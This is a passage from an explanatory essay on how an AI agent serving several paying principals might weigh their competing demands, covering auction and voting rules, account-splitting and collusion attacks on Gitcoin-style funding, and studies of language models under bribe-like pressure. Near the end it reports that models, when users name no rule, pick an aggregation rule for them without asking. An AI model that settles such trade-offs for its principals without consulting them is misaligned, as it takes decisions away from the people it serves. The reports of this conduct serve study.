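No published experiment from 2026 seems to give a model conflicting requests from several people, vary the money attached to each, and record which one it follows. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether payments sway a model when its choice isn't set by an auction. In the flight experiments, raising the sponsor's commission had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that is an old model and only one side was paying. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) lists among its limitations that it used no monetary payments and only one principal.

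The closest recent test used hints of career advancement. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine models estimate figures in a company's accounts on behalf of a senior associate auditor. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for unpaid debts, the audit team expected $1.95 million, and the documents supported $1.4 million. Someone then called the model's estimate too high or too low without giving evidence. In some versions, the company's finance chief added that the company would soon be hiring and the auditor would have a good chance of getting a job, or the auditor's boss mentioned an upcoming promotion round.

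Models moved their estimates in the requested direction less often after a hint (52 of 1,484 trials) than after an irrelevant remark of similar length (194 of 1,484). When the finance chief hinted at a job, the models referred the matter to someone senior in 611 of 742 trials, up from 40. OpenAI's three GPT-6 models reported the boss's hint 72% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

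A model that resists Wang's hints might still favour the cycling club that pays more, because a club does nothing wrong by offering $8 for a repair. A company's job offer to its auditor, by contrast, looks like a bribe, and the accounting profession's code of ethics treats it as a threat to independence.

An experimenter could test directly whether payment affects a model's choice by giving it two requests from users of equal rank, with $10 attached to one and $8 to the other, then swapping the amounts. If the choice changed with the swap, the money would be affecting it. The experimenter could repeat the test with instructions to consider payment, instructions to ignore it, and no instructions about it. The amounts would have to come from a payment system that the model could check, because when everyone shares one user role, anyone can type that they have paid $1,000.

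## Rules for weighing paid demands

An agent that serves several people needs a rule for turning their offers into one choice. The mapping agent adds up the dollars, but its volunteer could have picked another rule, and the same offers might then have led to a different job. The delivery company offers $10 for the route planner (job A), and four cycling clubs offer $2 each for the repair (job B). Assume that each offer equals what the job is worth to the payer.

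| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single bid | $10 | $2 | A |
| Largest total | $10 | $8 | A |
| One payer, one vote | 1 | 4 | B |
| Sum of square roots | 3.16 | 5.66 | B |
| Sum of square roots, after the company splits its money among ten accounts | 10 | 5.66 | A |

A vote doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels, so the company would lose by four to one even if A were worth $1,000 to it. Adding up the dollars instead leaves out how many people are behind them. Adding the square roots of the payers' offers is a compromise, because someone who offers 100 times as much gets only ten times the weight. But this fails if the company poses as ten payers with $1 each, and even four accounts would be enough.

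### Charging each payer for what the others lose

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* rule, or VCG, extends the second-price auction to choices that affect several payers. Each payer reports what each action is worth to them, and the agent takes the action with the largest total. Each payer then owes whatever the others lose because that payer took part. Without the company, the agent would do B, which is worth $8 to the clubs. With the company, it does A, which is worth nothing to the clubs, so the company owes $8. The clubs owe nothing, but the $8 goes to the project, not to them.

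*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) explains that, in a single auction, VCG picks the action with the greatest total value, makes honest reports the best strategy and never charges anyone more than they gain. VCG also removes the usual reason for free-riding. If the repair is worth $3 to each of the four clubs, B wins by $12 to $10. Any three clubs value the repair at only $9 in total, so each club changes the result and owes the $1 difference. A club that reports $2 instead of $3 still pays $1, and a club that reports 50 cents loses the repair.

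The clubs pay $4 in total for a job that would have cost them just over $10 if they had paid what they bid. This is good for the clubs but less good for a project that needs money for computing.

Groups can also cheat VCG very easily. If two of the clubs that value the repair at $2 claim that it is worth $11 each, B now wins by $26 to $10. B would still have won if either of the two had stayed away, so neither changed the result and neither pays. The clubs get the repair for free, although A was worth more. The two have to trust each other, because a club that claimed $11 alone would owe $4 for a repair worth only $2 to it. But a club with a second account can make both claims itself, without having to trust anyone.

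### Adding a bystander

None of these scores includes effects on people who haven't paid. Suppose the route planner would send delivery vans down a side street and disturb a resident's sleep, a harm valued at $5. If the agent subtracts that from A's total, A is worth $5 and B is worth $8, so the agent does the repair. Any harm above $2 would also lead it to choose the repair.

The company could still win if it valued A enough. If A were worth $15 to the company, A's total would be $10 after subtracting the harm, and under VCG the company would owe $13, which is the clubs' $8 plus the resident's $5.

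Someone has to estimate the $5 harm to the resident. The agent could let the resident join the auction and report the harm, but VCG would then charge the resident $2, because the report moved the payers from an outcome worth $10 to them to one worth $8. The victim of a sandwich trade is in a similar position if they can pay to be left alone, which is better than being exploited but worse than never having been a target. If the agent accepts residents' claims without charging them, they can exaggerate for free. The agent could estimate the harm itself, which avoids both problems but gives a lot of power to whoever decides how it does so.

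An agent that counts harms to bystanders should presumably count benefits too, but the more fully it counts bystanders, the less the payments affect its choices. The thousand walkers with old phones would each gain 50 cents from the repair, which adds $500 to B's total. The offers of $10 and $8 then barely matter, and the agent is mostly acting on its own estimate of what people need.

### Whether a rich payer's dollar should count for less

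The best argument for letting payments decide is that an offer costs the payer something, so it shows how much they care. A price also deters people who don't care much, as the fees for messages to Neuro-sama and Freysa did.

The argument against weighing demands by the amount offered is that people with more money can offer more for the same benefit. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that it is hard to link what people would pay to how much they benefit, especially when their wealth is unequal.

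The agent could correct for this by counting each of the company's dollars as one fifth of a dollar. A's score would then fall from $10 to $2, and B would win easily. Subtracting the resident's $5 would bring A to minus $3, which is worse than doing nothing. To beat the clubs' $8, A would have to be worth more than $65 to the company.

A weight of one fifth would be about right if the company were a person with five times as much money as a club member, and if each doubling of someone's wealth halved what a dollar was worth to them. But the company's money belongs to shareholders, some of whom may be poorer than the cyclists, and its customers may gain from faster deliveries. A discount also gives the company a reason to hide its bids. It could give $10 to a courier, who then bids for A at full weight, so the agent would need to know where each payer's money came from as well as who they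 were. The result is also sensitive to the size of the discount, since the company wins if each of its dollars counts as 85 cents and loses if each counts as 75.

Economists often reply that the agent should still act on the payments, and that governments should address inequality by moving money from rich people to poor ones. This makes sense if the transfers happen. A volunteer with a mapping project can't arrange them, and a club that can't afford the repair gains nothing from compensation that someone could have paid but didn't.

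The volunteer can more easily issue equal budgets of credits that have no use outside the project. Under *quadratic voting*, a payer who casts *V* votes spends *V*² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit and the ninth costs 17. In an example where each of the five payers gets 100 credits for the month, the company spends 81 on A and gets nine votes. If each of the four clubs spends 9 credits on B, they get three votes each and win 12 to 9. If they care less and spend only 4 credits each, they get eight votes in total and the company wins.

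Under quadratic voting, the price of a set of votes is the square of their number, in credits. A minority that cares strongly can therefore beat a majority that cares little, even without having more money. Idle demands use up credits that payers could have spent the following week. Lalley and Weyl proved that, under certain conditions, this price leads people to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. However, their proof assumes that each person has only one account, and the credits don't pay for the agent's computing.

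### What splitting accounts costs

That assumption is a serious problem for any system that lets people open accounts freely. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) works out how much someone can gain by splitting their money between accounts under a square-root rule. A sum *w* split equally among *n* accounts gives *n*√(*w*/*n*) votes, √*n* times as many as a single account would give.

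A fee for each account doesn't restore the rule's purpose. If every account costs *c* to open and use, the best plan is to leave *c* in each one after the fee, so a budget of *a* buys *a*/(2√*c*) votes. At 10 cents per account, the company would open 50 accounts with 10 cents in each and get 15.8 votes for its $10. The clubs could do the same with their $8 and get 12.6 votes. The ratio is again 10 to 8, the same as if the rule simply added up dollars. If the clubs are honest and keep one account each, they do much worse.

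Bennett and colleagues replayed ten recent votes at each of five DAOs as if each account's voting power were the square root of its tokens. At Uniswap, matching the votes actually cast would take about $303 million of tokens under the usual rule of one vote per token. Under the square root rule, an attacker could match them with about $75,000 of tokens split across many accounts, while the same tokens in one account would provide only 0.4% of the votes needed. These estimates assume that honest voters don't split their tokens or turn out in larger numbers when they notice an attack, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were well off.

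They recommend combining rules, such as requiring a proposal to win both a square-root vote and an ordinary token vote. This would stop cheap attacks that rely on splitting accounts, since splitting doesn't help in the token vote. It would also leave the mapping agent with nothing to do today, because A loses the square-root vote and B loses the token vote, which here counts dollars.

### Gitcoin

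Gitcoin, which funds open-source software and other shared projects, has used a square-root rule with real money. Under *quadratic funding*, a matching fund tops up donations so that, before any limits, each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. The clubs' four donations of $2 would bring B (4 × √2)², or $32, of which the fund would pay $24. The company's single $10 donation would bring A $10 and no match. If the company split its $10 equally among ten accounts, A would get $100, including $90 from the fund.

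Splitting accounts is more tempting here than in a vote because it brings in cash. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) reports that Gitcoin flagged 27.9% of users in its twelfth funding round, and that these users had made 21.7% of the contributions. It estimates that Sybil accounts were 2.6 times as common as in the previous round. According to its *GR14 Governance Brief*, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors (36%) in the fourteenth round and estimated that catching them had kept $879,000 from going to the wrong projects.

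These are counts of accounts that looked suspicious, and they depend on how strictly Gitcoin set its detection model. They also vary widely between rounds. The fourteenth round had 7.8 times as many blocked accounts as the thirteenth, but only twice as many as the twelfth. Gitcoin attributes much of the activity to people who donated from many accounts in the hope of receiving free tokens later. Their donations distorted the matching fund, although they weren't trying to steer it.

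Gitcoin later made donors prove that they were separate people. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) describes its Passport system, in which donors link social media accounts and put up some tokens. In a later set of rounds, Gitcoin counted only donations of at least $1 from donors with a Passport score of at least 15, removed suspected Sybil accounts and bots, and capped how much of the matching fund a project could get. The company's ten $1 donations would have met the minimum, so stopping them would have depended on the Passport check and the cap.

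Identity checks don't stop real people from colluding. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) gives the simplest case. Two project owners have $100 each. If each donates only to their own project, each project gets $100, but if each gives $50 to both projects, each project gets (2 × √50)², or $200. If one owner gives nothing back, the other loses $50. But projects can enter every Gitcoin round, so an owner who cheats can expect no help next time.

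The same trick works in votes. Optimism's grant programme had a fixed list of voters who couldn't open extra accounts. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that, under a square-root rule, two of them could still each have gained 41% more voting power by backing each other's favourites.

Collusion is hard to measure, because two people who trade donations look like two friends who admire each other's work. For this reason, *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), which proposed quadratic funding, calls collusion perhaps the method's greatest challenge. It recommends auditing small groups that give large sums and setting fines much larger than the fraud.

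### When there is another job tomorrow

The example so far assumes that the agent has time for only one job. If it can do the other job tomorrow, the clubs lose much less when the company wins. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends VCG to a series of choices by charging each payer, at every step, for the value the others lose from then on because of its presence.

One example is a machine that does one job per day, where each day's delay takes 10% off a job's value. The agent should do the company's job, A, today and the clubs' $8 job, B, tomorrow. The company then owes the 80 cents the clubs lose by waiting, instead of the full $8. If a third party has a job C worth $5, doing A first also delays C from the second day to the third. That costs the third party 45 cents, so the company owes $1.25 in total.

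Each payer ends up with what its presence adds to the total, so no payer does better by leaving early or by lying about what it has learned since yesterday. In Bergemann and Välimäki's model, the payments also leave the organiser with a surplus at every step. But the organiser can run a deficit when a buyer and a seller trade repeatedly, a case Yoon (2021) examines in *Dynamic mechanism design*. Athey and Segal found an efficient alternative in which the payments balance in every period, according to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), so a project could return the money to the payers as a group.

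To set the charges, an agent must know how today's job will affect everyone's future, which a real agent would have to learn. Leon and Etesami designed a version that learns from the bids and comes close to the ideal rule in the long run. They warn that a dishonest bidder can steer such a system into a bad situation, and that it may take many rounds to recover.

People can also differ in how patient they are. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They could each pay $1 million to renovate it and then each earn $6 million a year. Alice values next year's money at two thirds of this year's and Bob values it at one third, so Alice wants to renovate now and Bob never wants to. An agent that maximises the sum of their valuations waits exactly two years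 and then renovates, for a total of $14.1 million, compared with $13 million for renovating now and $13.5 million for never renovating.

At the outset, Bob valued a dollar in the third year at a ninth of a dollar in the first, while Alice valued it at four ninths. The further ahead the agent plans, the more weight the more patient person gets in the sum, even if the two started as equals. The hotel looks the same in the first year as in the third, so the agent has to keep track of time to apply the right weights.

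### Giving more weight to whoever predicts well

A similar shift happens when principals disagree about facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) first presented this result, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20, and neither cares about its colour. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

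A robot that always splits the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this in advance, and Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights for Alice and Bob can give them both an expected 27.

A plan is efficient if no other plan would look better to one principal without looking worse to another, with each judging by their own beliefs. To act efficiently, an agent must multiply each principal's weight by the probability that this principal gave to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and Alice thought a red cake nine times as likely as Bob did, seeing a red cake makes the ratio 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. A second observation that Alice thought nine times as likely as Bob did would make it 81 to 1.

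This resembles the Hayek machine, where programs that overestimated what a step was worth lost their money. But Alice's weight rises because she was right about a cake, which doesn't make her wishes more deserving. If the delivery company has better data than the clubs, it would predict better and gradually take over a shared agent without paying anything, and the clubs would have agreed to this in advance.

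A club whose weight had fallen to a few percent might not accept the change, and would have good reason to withdraw or demand new terms. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they leave for future work the case where principals later keep some control over the agent.

### Learning what people want by watching them work

All of these rules need honest reports, and a payer may have reason to lie. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people but doesn't know what they want. The robot watches each person act, works out their preferences, and then does whatever has the greatest total value. One version makes people's values comparable by assuming that each person's values add up to the same total. For the mapping agent, that would give every payer one point for its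 only favourite, and B would win four to one.

People who know the robot is watching may exaggerate. Gibbard's theorem implies that, without payments, honesty can be everyone's best strategy whatever they want only if a single person decides or only two outcomes are possible. If the rule can use chance, it can also mix rules of these kinds. A plain vote between A and B is safe because nobody gains by voting for the job they like less, but if a compromise C is added, people may again gain by exaggerating.

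Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same theorem to training language models on people's judgements. They prove that if *k* people give feedback, any method that makes honesty everyone's best strategy can do *k* times worse than the best result, so with five payers it might achieve only a fifth of the possible value. Existing methods that ignore dishonest feedback can do even worse, because one person who exaggerates about something irrelevant can ruin the result for everyone.

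The remedy relies on medians, which exaggeration affects much less than sums. In the mapping example, the company prefers A by $10 and each club prefers B by $2. The median payer prefers B by $2, and the company can't change that by claiming $1,000. Honesty is still only approximately the best strategy, and the remedy needs extra assumptions about which results are possible. Like a vote, it also doesn't reflect how strongly the company prefers A.

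Fickinger and Critch propose giving the demonstrations real consequences. Suppose each payer works on the map for some time before the agent takes over and keeps whatever that work achieves, so that a payer who pretends to want something else wastes that time. If the value of each step is a whole number no higher than *M*, and payers care more than *M* times as much about the results of their own work as about the agent's, then honesty is always best. Weaker incentives also help. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that allow manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when voters care equally about their own results and the agent's.

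This rule requires effort from people, so it deters lying without favouring those with money, though it does favour those with spare time. It suits an agent that does a small part of the work. If a capable agent does nearly all of it, people have little effort of their own to lose by lying.

### Limits that no bid can buy past

A large enough bid can always outweigh a weight. When the agent counts the resident's lost sleep as $5, it is in effect offering to ruin that sleep for a price, which a company that values A at $15 will pay. With a *limit*, the agent removes the forbidden action from the list before it looks at any offers. Order-flow auctions on Ethereum do this when they reject every bid to trade ahead of a user.

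Limits make sense for harms that money can't repair, such as publishing where someone lives, and for actions that would break the decision rule, such as deleting a rival's bid. They work badly for small harms, because an agent that refused every job that harmed a bystander even slightly would do very little.

Payers are a poor choice to set these limits, since they would be deciding what their own money could buy. Whoever collects the payments, such as a platform that sells advertisers influence over a chatbot's replies, also has a conflict of interest, because each limit reduces revenue.

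Gitcoin divided the job among three teams. According to *FDD*, a description of Gitcoin's anti-fraud group, one team set and enforced the rules on which projects could receive money, another removed dishonest voters, and a third reviewed the results. Donors decided only how much each eligible project got. This is probably better than a single gatekeeper, but all three teams belonged to the same group, and someone could try to get around the rules by influencing the people who set them.

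Asking everyone affected to agree on the limits wouldn't work for a large public. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a group's shared preferences shrink quickly as the group grows, until almost nothing specific is left. It concludes that whose values count depends on the context and that the parties have to negotiate.

If nobody specifies how to weigh competing demands, a language model will usually choose a rule without asking. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models two users' ratings of five options. In the main cases, one option had the highest total rating and another was best for whichever user was less satisfied. If the mapping agent had an option C worth $3 to the company and $1 to each club, a rule that favors the least satisfied payer would select it, because it is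 the only option that gives everyone something. Its total of $7 is the lowest of the three.

All three models applied either rule perfectly when told to. When the users named no rule, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of these cases, but they differed in which one they favoured. When the users said that they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models asked them first in all but one of 3,600 cases. So the company and the clubs could probably keep control of the rule by saying at the start that they want to choose it. The resident on the side street isn't in the conversation, so someone else would have to raise the issue of the vans.
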